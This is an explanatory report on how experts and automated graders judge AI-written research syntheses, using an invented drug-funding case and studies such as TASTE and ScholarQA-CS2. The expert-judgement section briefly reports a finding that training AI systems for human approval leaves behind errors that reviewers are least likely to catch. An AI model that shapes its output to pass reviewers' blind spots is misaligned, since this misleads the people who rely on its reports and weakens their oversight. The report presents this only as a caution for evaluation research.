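# Judging AI-written research reports when the right answers arrive slowly

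## What is a research synthesis, and why can its correctness take years to establish?

A research synthesis is a text that gathers evidence from many sources and draws conclusions from it. Examples include a medical review of every trial of one drug and a briefing that advises a government on flood defences. A person can take weeks or months to write one. An AI deep research system, which searches for sources, reads them and writes a long cited report in answer to a question, can produce one in minutes. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer such systems.

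Most of these systems run the same loop. As *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes it, the system splits the question into smaller queries, finds and reads sources, updates its internal state and repeats these steps until it has enough to write the report. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the loop to three actions, which are searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. The fetched pages form an evidence pool, and the model writes its report from that pool and the question. A good report, on their account, bases its statements on the pool, reconciles conflicting sources and covers what the question asked. Typical failures are relying on whichever source came up first, filling gaps with unsupported claims and drifting away from the question.

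All of these qualities are assessed by comparing the report with its sources or with the question, not with the world. A report can therefore have all of them and still reach a false conclusion, because its sources were wrong or because the matter is still open. Such cases lack ground truth, the correct answer against which someone could score a claim or judgement. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the reliable evaluation of long research-style reports "an open and pressing challenge".

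### Five claims from one report

Suppose a charitable foundation can pay for one of two drug programmes, A and B, both aimed at preventing heart attacks. It puts the question to a deep research system, which returns forty pages and recommends A. (The foundation, the drugs and all their figures are invented.) Among the claims in the report are these:

| Claim | What would settle it | Time needed |
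|---|---|---|
| "A's mid-stage trial enrolled 412 patients" | The trial's entry in a public registry | Minutes |
| "The published analysis of that trial is sound" | Redoing the analysis from patient records | Months, and a statistician's fee |
| "The evidence as a whole favours A" | No record to look up; experts have to weigh it | Days for an opinion, no date for an answer |
| "A's next large trial will succeed" | The result of the trial | About four years |
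| "A's benefit is worth its risk" | Agreement on how much a prevented heart attack counts against a serious bleed | Perhaps never |

A reader who checks only the enrolment figure learns that the system copied a number correctly. The foundation's decision depends on the rest of the table, which is slow to check for different reasons.

No amount of money or skill can show today whether the large trial will succeed, even if its protocol states in advance exactly what will count as success. The foundation's choice also affects which results will ever exist. If it funds A and nobody else funds B, B's trial never runs, and a success for A will not show that A was the better choice.

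The patient records already contain the answer to whether the published analysis is sound, but somebody has to pay to extract it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the sum of two 900-digit numbers as a case where checking takes about as long as doing the work, and adds that some proposals take far longer to check than to make. The sentence about the analysis is like those proposals, because the system wrote it in a second or two and checking it takes far longer.

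There is no accepted method for weighing benefit against risk. Two cardiologists with the same complete data can disagree because one is more concerned about bleeding, and more data will not resolve their disagreement. The claim that "the evidence as a whole favours A" has some of the same problem, because there is no agreed rule for how much weight to give a small randomised trial against a large observational study. A later large trial will not settle whether that claim was correct either, since the evidence available today may favour a drug that later fails.

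The cause matters because each one has a different remedy. Slow answers require waiting, expensive checks require money, and disputed standards require argument. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the usual split between easy and hard to verify for grouping many different kinds of task under "hard". One commenter there expects AI to take over the merely expensive tasks much sooner than the others. If so, the soundness of the trial's analysis could move up the table within a few years while the last row stays where it is.

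### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Claims can also be sorted by how clear the standard of success is, regardless of how long the answer takes to arrive. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute about handing AI safety research to AI agents, uses a distinction that Leike drew in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (2024). Crisp tasks have clear evaluation criteria, which means people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

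Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists were able to correct this mistake because they could test the idea with experiments. This kind of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

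A claim with a crisp criterion can still take years to check, as the large trial does with its four-year wait. "The evidence as a whole favours A" is fuzzy and probably hard to supervise, partly because people combine related evidence badly. Suppose five studies favour A, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five measured the same blood marker instead of heart attacks, and the only danger is a 20% chance that the marker predicts nothing, the chance that all five mislead is 1 in 5, even though the report's five citations look the same in both cases.

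Fuzziness also affects what AI systems' published test scores mean. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so benchmarks tend to leave them out. A high benchmark score is therefore better evidence that a system will get claims like the enrolment figure right than that it will get the recommendation right.

### Verification debt

When a report took months to write, a few days of checking added little to the total. Now checking is most of the work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to serve as a rough filter against unreliable ones, and that AI has removed much of that labour without a comparable reduction in the work of checking. A checker has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether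 the evidence supports the claim. Each reader who wants to verify the text has to repeat this work, though the text was written only once. A field can keep up only if the time needed to check one text, multiplied by the number of texts, stays within the hours its members have. If the foundation's one medical adviser needs two days per report and works 200 days a year, the adviser can check at most 100 reports a year, a number that a deep research system could write in an afternoon or so.

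AI can help with the checking too. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, agree, but argue that automated checkers still miss many serious errors. Some of their evidence dates from 2025, so checkers may miss fewer now. Ma's argument against counting on better checkers applies however good they are today, because a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible texts, while a better checker still has to work through each one in turn.

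*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines verification debt as the validation work still outstanding before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. The debt starts when someone builds on an unchecked claim. The foundation can keep "the published analysis is sound" in a file of unchecked ideas for a year without creating any debt, but drawing up a five-year budget that assumes the claim does create it. The debt grows with each further step, because an error would then spoil more work and be harder to trace. The claim may well be true, but the foundation lacks an adequate basis for relying on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi grant that checking everything would bring research to a halt, so they ask instead for "decision gates", points at which an accountable person either has the claims behind the next step examined or openly accepts them as unchecked.

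Zong and Zhang apply the same term to whole research communities, where unresolved claims pile up when new work arrives faster than people can process it. They add that polished prose, figures and citations are a weaker sign of reliability as they get easier to generate. A forty-page report with 150 references used to be evidence, at least, that somebody had spent a long time on the subject.

The clearest sign of strain so far comes from arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced on 1 October that each submitter could send in at most two papers a month, and called the policy a stopgap. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to nearly double again, to 40,363. Those 40,363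 submissions came with almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The cap, which does not limit the number of submitters, did not reduce total submissions at once. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported a record 42,152 in October. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, agrees that the load on volunteers is a hard problem but objects that human capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month.

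These numbers show that screening has fallen behind writing, but not how many of the papers are wrong, because arXiv's moderators check whether a paper meets basic scholarly standards and do not test its results. Most of the papers are also not research syntheses. The closest case is an earlier rule on survey articles. In October 2025, as Ma recounts, arXiv's computer science section began to require prior peer review for them, reasoning that generative AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write.

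### Expert judgement, proxies and delayed verification

The foundation has to choose this year, so it needs some way to judge the report before the large trial ends.

It can ask an expert, such as a cardiologist, to read the report and judge whether the reasoning holds and whether A looks like the better choice. This takes days and can address every row of the table, including the last. But experts share blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that training AI systems for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

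The foundation can also use a proxy, something measurable now that stands in for ground truth. A source check tests whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that people use to score a report, and an automated grader is a language model that does the scoring instead. A consistency test gives the system the same question several times to see whether its recommendation stays the same. Each of these covers only part of what the foundation wants to know. Zong and Zhang therefore propose a ladder of checks. Somebody who has looked up one citation may say only "I checked this component", which is several levels below reproducing the whole analysis.

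Delayed verification means scoring a report, or someone's judgement of it, after the outcome is known. It comes too late for this grant, but it can show which experts and proxies to trust next time. A backtest shortens the wait by using a past question and showing the system only what people knew at an earlier date. Its typical weakness is leakage, where the system receives information about the outcome that it isn't supposed to have.

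### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is how far a judgement or score tracks what it is meant to measure. Suppose two cardiologists each read ten reports like the foundation's and predict whether the recommended drug's large trial will succeed. They make the same prediction for nine of the reports, and when the trials end, three of those nine predictions prove right. They disagree on the tenth, where one of them is right. They therefore agreed 90% of the time, but one was correct 40% of the time and the other 30%. This could easily happen if both had learned to trust the same blood marker.

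Agreement between the two does not establish that they are correct, but disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. If they had differed on four of the ten yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them would have been wrong on each of those four. They would have made at least four errors in twenty predictions, so their average accuracy could have been at most 80%.

Four statistics come up constantly in work on these questions.

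**Percentage agreement** is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two experts sort the same 100 reports into acceptable and unacceptable. They both accept 70 and both reject 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each expert accepting 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 of the 100 reports, so their percentage agreement is 80%.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects that figure for chance. Each expert accepted 80% of the reports. Two people accepting reports at random at that rate would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. If each expert had accepted only half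 of the reports, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between sets of reports with different acceptance rates.

**Rank correlation** measures how closely two judges agree on the order of things. For example, an expert might rank five reports 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 while an automated grader ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's version squares the difference in rank for each report and adds up the squares, which gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. With n reports and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's version compares pairs of reports. The judges order eight of the ten pairs the same way and two differently, so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both versions run from −1 to 1 and ignore absolute quality, so the correlation could be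 high even if the expert considered all five reports useless.

The **Brier score** for a set of forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the report gave A's trial an 80% chance of success and B's 30%, another funder paid for B, and A succeeded while B failed. The score is ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065, whereas answering 50% every time always scores 0.25. Exaggeration worsens the score on average. If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.25. But two trials are far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and a foundation that collected one such result every four years would need forty years to gather ten.

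## How far do experts agree about the quality of a report?

The foundation could ask two cardiologists instead of one to judge its report on drugs A and B. Whether they agree will depend partly on how the foundation asks the question, how far the report stands out from its alternatives, and whether the cardiologists talk to each other before answering. In experiments from 2026, the rate at which pairs of experts gave the same verdict ranged from less than half to almost 90%.

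### Ways of asking

An absolute score rates a report on a fixed scale, such as 7 out of 10. It works for a single report and can show that every report in a batch is poor, but two cardiologists who think equally well of a report may give it a 7 and a 5. In a pairwise comparison, an expert reads two reports on the same question and picks the better one, so a strict marker and a lenient one can still agree. Ranking extends this to three or more reports. An expert who ranks three reports makes three pairwise comparisons while reading only three texts. Experts can also judge each dimension separately, such as coverage of the literature or support for the claims. Separate judgments show where a report went wrong, but somebody still has to decide how much each fault matters.

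*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared scores with pairwise choices as ways to judge the beauty of images. Panels of five people chose between the images in 612 pairs and also scored images one at a time on a five-level scale. When they chose directly, at least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of the pairs. When the researchers inferred each person's preferences from the scores, that share fell to 52.7%. The gap could be larger or smaller for reports, because a forty-page report takes much longer to judge than a picture, which takes seconds.

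A pairwise choice leaves open whether the winner is any good. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, therefore let their judges answer "tie" or "both bad" as well. They recruited 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics in their own fields. Each researcher saw two anonymous literature reviews side by side and answered five questions about them. Where more than one researcher judged the same pair, they agreed as follows:

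| Question | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Which review covers the literature more completely? | 83.3% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 55.6% |
| Which organises earlier work better? | 63.9% |
| Which suggests better directions for research? | 55.6% |
| Which would you rather start from? | 86.1% |

The researchers agreed most on which review was better overall, even though they often disagreed about the individual qualities that should inform that choice. Readers may all prefer a clearly better review but for different reasons. Agreement on claim support was surprisingly low, given that anyone can check whether a citation supports a sentence. However, *LitReview Arena* (2026) allowed the researchers to check citations without requiring it, and two researchers who check different citations can honestly reach opposite verdicts.

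Zhao and colleagues do not state how many pairs these figures are based on. All five are multiples of 1/36, so there may have been as few as 36 pairs. With that many, the gap between 86.1% and 55.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 86.1% and 83.3% is only one pair.

### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, consists of 200 real computer science questions and an automated grader that scores reports on them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the grader's scores match expert opinion, so they also had to measure how far experts agree with each other.

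Five annotators hired through the freelance platform Upwork, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree, judged the reports for an average of $31 an hour. For each question, an annotator read three reports from a pool of six systems, which included OpenAI's deep research system, Elicit and Perplexity, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25. The 200 questions, with three pairs of reports each, gave 600 pairwise judgements, and two annotators worked on every comparison.

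The two annotators agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. They could choose the first report, the second, or a tie, so if they used all three verdicts equally often, they would agree a third of the time by chance. On that assumption, Cohen's kappa would be (0.55 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.33.

In the 55.0% figure, a pair counts as a disagreement when one annotator sees a tie and the other a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in these cases raises agreement to 82.9%. This cannot be quite right, since even half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, and if they gave that, the annotators picked opposite winners on about 17% of the pairs, and one saw a tie and the other a winner on another 28%.

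The annotators disagreed partly because they cared about different qualities. Hwang and colleagues later had them score separate qualities as well as award medals. Although they had read the same instructions, one annotator's medals most closely followed that person's own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's followed how fully the citations supported the claims. These two could have given a report different medals even if they agreed on every fact about it.

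Agreement also depended on which systems were compared. Annotators agreed on 55.3% of pairs when comparing the two top-ranked systems, and on 73.1% when comparing the best with the worst. This makes it hard to compare agreement across benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues list others that report 68% or 84%, but figures that high can result from including one system that everybody dislikes or counting ties more generously.

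The automated grader agreed with the annotators on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. When both annotators gave the same verdict, the grader matched it 62.4% of the time.

Studies of this kind are small because they need experts' time. *CompareDR* (November 2026), a benchmark that covers newer systems such as ChatGPT's deep research mode running on GPT-6, tests its scores against human preferences on 80 pairs of reports. If agreement on 80 independent pairs were 50%, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

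### Why system rankings hold up better than single verdicts

Hwang and colleagues ranked the six systems by the annotators' medals and again by the automated scores. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.40. For individual reports it was 0.25. When they kept only the comparisons on which the annotators agreed, the correlation rose to 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for individual reports.

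Averaging accounts for much of this difference. Suppose system X writes better reports than system Y, but a single comparison favours X only 60% of the time because questions vary and judges are erratic. Six systems form fifteen pairs, so 600 judgements come to about 40 per pair. Over 40 independent comparisons, X wins a majority about 87% of the time, and over 100, about 97%.

Averaging does not remove an error that affects every comparison in the same direction. The annotators placed Elicit fifth out of six, while the automated grader placed it second. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format to keep style from swaying the annotators, and they suspect that this hurt Elicit's reports in particular. Without Elicit, the correlation between the rankings rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the comparisons where annotators agreed. The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it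 looks, because it covers only five systems and was calculated after removing the one that fitted worst.

Such a ranking can help someone choose which deep research system to subscribe to. It helps the foundation much less, because the foundation already has one report from one system, and a system that wins 60% of its comparisons still loses 40%.

### Near and deep expertise

Computer scientists are not experts in every part of their field, so Hwang and colleagues ran two further experiments to see whether knowing more about a question's topic changes an expert's verdict. In the near-expert setting, four annotators each picked five existing questions in or close to their own field. In the deep-expert setting, all five annotators each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and then judged the resulting reports. Besides awarding medals, they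 flagged irrelevant passages, scored coverage and checked the citations for five to eight central claims, which took 90 minutes per set of three reports.

Annotators' preferences agreed less with the automated grader's overall score when the annotators had deeper knowledge, although such knowledge might be expected to make their verdicts less noisy and so closer to the score. Agreement was 65.0% in the near-expert setting and 57.3% in the deep-expert setting, and Kendall's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader can estimate how a general researcher would see a report but cannot yet reproduce a specialist's assessment.

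The evidence for this is thin. The two settings had only 60 and 75 pairs, so chance alone could produce a gap of eight points. The questions also differed, and another system, Falcon, replaced Elicit in the deep-expert setting. Agreement with the grader rose from 43.3% to 54.7% on which passages were relevant, but fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on whether citations fully supported the claims. Only one annotator judged each question, so the experiment cannot show whether specialists agree with each other more than generalists do.

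A follow-up gives better evidence that depth of expertise matters. Hwang and colleagues showed the annotators 151 places in 20 reports where their relevance judgments differed from the grader's, along with any reasons the grader had given. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own answers at similar rates, about 15% to 17% of the time. But near-experts were more likely to switch to the grader's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the disagreement a matter of opinion. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

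So if the foundation shows a general physician the AI system's argument for drug A before asking for an opinion, the physician's answer may partly reflect that argument. A specialist in heart drugs is probably harder to sway, though the experiment involved computer scientists judging relevance rather than doctors judging treatments.

### AI-written against expert-written syntheses

Experts can also compare AI-written syntheses with syntheses that people wrote, without being told which is which. The best-known comparison tested OpenScholar, an open system that answers scientific questions from a store of 45 million papers. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that 16 scientists compared its answers with answers written by experts in the subject. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time.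 When the team ran OpenScholar's search and citation procedure on GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, the figure rose to 70%. They preferred the answers GPT-4o wrote without that procedure only 32% of the time.

These results are harder to interpret because the AI answers were longer. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), the human answers averaged 424 words, while those from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447. The OpenScholar team attributes the advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth of information. Scientists may be right to prefer fuller answers, but the human experts might also have covered more if they had written another thousand words. Nature Asia (2026) reports the team's view that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

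Human writers did much better against AI in *LitReview Arena* than in the OpenScholar study. Across 904 comparisons with expert-written drafts in which the judge named a winner, AI drafts won 208, or 23.0%. This figure pools nine systems of very different quality, all released in 2025. On the paper's scale for overall usefulness, human drafts rated 1,669, GPT-5.2 rated 1,449 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 400. GPT-5.2 came close to the human drafts on claim support, and trailed most on organisation and research suggestions. OpenScholar may have done better against people because its answers were a page or two long, whereas a literature review has to organise a whole field. The two studies also had different judges, subjects and human writers, which could also explain the difference.

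*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports a third comparison, in which experts scored research summaries written by humans and by GPT-5's deep research mode. The summaries were about the same length, and the AI ones averaged 8.06, against 7.97 for the human ones. But the intraclass correlation between the experts, which measures how much the differences in scores reflect the summaries rather than the scorers, was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. When experts agree this little on which summaries are good, nearly equal averages are weak evidence that the two sets are equally good.

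### TASTE

In *TASTE*, a benchmark from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tried to reduce expert disagreement, which the studies described above had largely accepted. They used proposals for AI safety research, which resemble the recommendation in the foundation's report because each names a problem and argues for a course of action that nobody has yet tried.

They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 infer what questions might have prompted 93 proposals by professional researchers. They then added some questions of their own and filtered the set down to 45. The same model wrote proposals for each question, and a long selection process kept three per question, or 135 in all. The judges were ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

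Four researchers judged each question's proposals. Each first worked alone, scoring every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher's work) and stating weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each revised their own scores. A group of five questions took 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or roughly 90 expert hours for the whole set.

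Two people who have just talked will naturally sound more alike. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the conversation. The machine learning conference NeurIPS used a similar idea when it sent the same papers to two separate committees. The results were as follows, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
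|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Any | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

The starting point of 53% is close to a coin toss. *Ideation Arena* (2026) suggests that such low agreement was not limited to those ten researchers. Its 105 experts judged AI-generated research ideas, and on 3,888 comparisons with more than one judge, they agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time.

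Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all confidence levels fell from 53% to 49%. Counting only confident judgments, without discussion, helped a little. Agreement reached 68% only with both discussion and this restriction, which left 65 of the 353 comparisons (18%). One possible reason agreement fell at lower confidence is that partners talked each other into a view that the other pair, talking separately, did not share.

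The 68% is also uncertain, despite the 90 hours of work behind it. Baig and colleagues had 58 comparisons left after dropping ties, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement with the others rose only from 59% to 62%. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who ever reported strong confidence after discussion, but the other six supplied only two to eight comparisons each. To test whether discussion had merely averaged out the partners' errors, Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores. This gave 57%, so the discussion seems to have added something that the scores did not contain.

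### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Anthropic's Fable 5 model summarise and classify 129 disagreements by main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
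| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The misreadings, the confusing passages and the gaps in knowledge make up 32%, and a conversation can often clear these up in minutes. Talking is less likely to settle the different expectations about facts. If one researcher thinks a technique will work on larger models and the other doubts it, a conversation may show them exactly where they differ, but only an experiment will show who is right. More data would not settle the disputes over weights, which resemble the foundation's question of how many prevented heart attacks are worth one serious bleed.

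These shares depend on one model's interpretation of the transcripts, and many disagreements probably had more than one cause. Still, the shares suggest that no amount of careful reading will remove all disagreement.

Baig and colleagues also ran a side experiment, without discussion or confidence ratings, in which researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time. The researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise. In an informal trial in December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

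### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

The idea of rating alone, hearing other views and then rating again is much older than TASTE. In the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, experts separately answer a questionnaire, receive a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a senior or forceful member has less influence over the rest.

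The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more conversation. Hemming and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018. Each expert first makes a private estimate, then sees the others' estimates and discusses the reasons behind them. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and a coordinator combines these, often by averaging them. The group does not have to reach a consensus, so an expert who remains unconvinced can keep their first estimate.

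Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA. The main differences are that their researchers talked in pairs and that they kept individual judgements instead of combining them. They also cite Navajas and colleagues, who found in 2018 that the pooled conclusions of a few small discussion groups were more accurate than the average of a large crowd. TASTE could measure only agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows which proposals are really better.

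The foundation could easily use the same procedure. It would ask its two cardiologists for separate written verdicts with a stated confidence, let them talk for an hour, and then collect separate revised verdicts. If they still disagreed, it could ask whether they expected different trial results or gave different weight to bleeding. The next step would depend on the reason for their disagreement, which an averaged score would hide.

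### How well AI models predict the researchers' choices

Baig and colleagues wanted a test for AI models, but 58 comparisons with 68% agreement would not make a good one. They also used the 1–5 scores to pair proposals written for different questions, and kept a pair only if one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. This left 166 pairs. A single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

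They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, but no researcher took the test. For most pairs of proposals, they took a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores might come from different people. The estimate also depends on which pairs of proposals they removed to meet the cap. When they removed pairs at random instead, it ranged from 70% to 82%.

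The models did far worse, with accuracy ranging from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5, where guessing would give 50%. The test had only 92 pairs, and Fable 5 was the only one of the 19 models to score distinguishably above chance, though only narrowly. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. The newest model in the test dates from July 2026.

The researchers and the models were both instructed to judge the proposals on their merits and not on how closely they answered the question. The models often did not follow this instruction when both proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. Part of the gap between models and researchers may therefore come from the models favoring proposals that answer the question closely, rather than from an inability to tell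 good research from bad.

### Does filtering just select the easy cases?

The filter Baig and colleagues used is less circular than it may seem, though a sceptic could say that it discards the hard comparisons and leaves the ones experts agree on. It uses one researcher's confidence and scores, while the agreement figure comes from other people. If the researcher's confidence were only bravado, filtering on it would not raise agreement with people who took no part in the conversation. But Baig and colleagues chose these filters after seeing which ones went with high agreement, so new data might give a lower figure.

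The remaining cases are certainly easier for people to judge. Among confident judgements after discussion, requiring a gap of at least two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of comparisons from 58 to 18. Four unusual proposals also raise agreement. They appear in 40 of the benchmark's 92 pairs, and without those pairs estimated human agreement drops from 77% to about 70%. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a model can spot a few proposals that stood out to the researchers.

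Yet the "easy" pairs cannot have been obvious to every competent reader, or the models would have scored higher. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers backed the benchmark's answer, Fable 5 scored only 64%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57%. The models mostly missed whatever the researchers were agreeing about. The researchers might have been recognising the real merit of the proposals, or they might share a taste, since all ten came from two organisations and read the same instructions on what good work looks like.

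Leaving hard cases out of a filtered benchmark is acceptable as long as nobody treats the 77% as a measure of how well researchers judge proposals in general. But a funder also has to decide the close calls, so it cannot restrict itself to the 18% of comparisons on which somebody feels sure.

The second half of the objection, that agreement is no evidence of truth, is nearly right. Disagreement does limit how accurate experts can be on average, as it did for the two cardiologists who read ten reports. Here, discussion and filtering raised agreement from 53% to 68%, which raised the highest possible average accuracy from 76.5% to 84% but doesn't show that the judgements became more accurate.

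Suppose that two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is either 0.8 or 0.2, so two researchers who each picked the worse proposal four times out of five would agree as often as two who picked the better one at that rate. Most people would guess 0.8 because they trust the researchers' training and experience. Baig and colleagues did not test this by carrying out the projects to see which ones succeeded.

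## Do expert judgements predict what later proves true?

Two cardiologists who both expect drug A to succeed may both be wrong. Finding out how often experts are right means recording their judgements, waiting for the outcomes and comparing the two. Researchers have done this with research ideas, published findings in the social sciences and forecasts of world events. None of these closely resembles a forty-page report on heart drugs, and in several cases people can still dispute what the outcome was.

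### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In an earlier study, experts scored ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a human expert or an AI agent had written them. The agent was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and its ideas scored higher. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry out the ideas, with 19 working on a human idea and 24 on an AI one. Each had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper. The work took 103 hours on average. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the results, again without knowing each idea's source, and each project received four or five reviews.

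The researchers named the topics they preferred, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. If the researchers had chosen their own ideas, the most skilled might have taken the ones that looked best, making it impossible to separate the quality of an idea from the skill of the person testing it. Random assignment also helps because an idea's high score is partly luck in who reviewed it. If only the top-scoring ideas were tested, the next reviewers would probably score them lower, whatever the experiments showed. With random draws, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out within each group.

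The average scores, out of 10, changed as follows:

| Measure | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

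The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures, going from ahead to behind on each. However, the final differences could easily be due to chance when each idea is counted as a single data point. Careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain their fall, because reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

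The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that a method would work. Afterwards, nearly all considered how well it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had raised before. Six of the AI ideas had included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas made almost no difference to the results.

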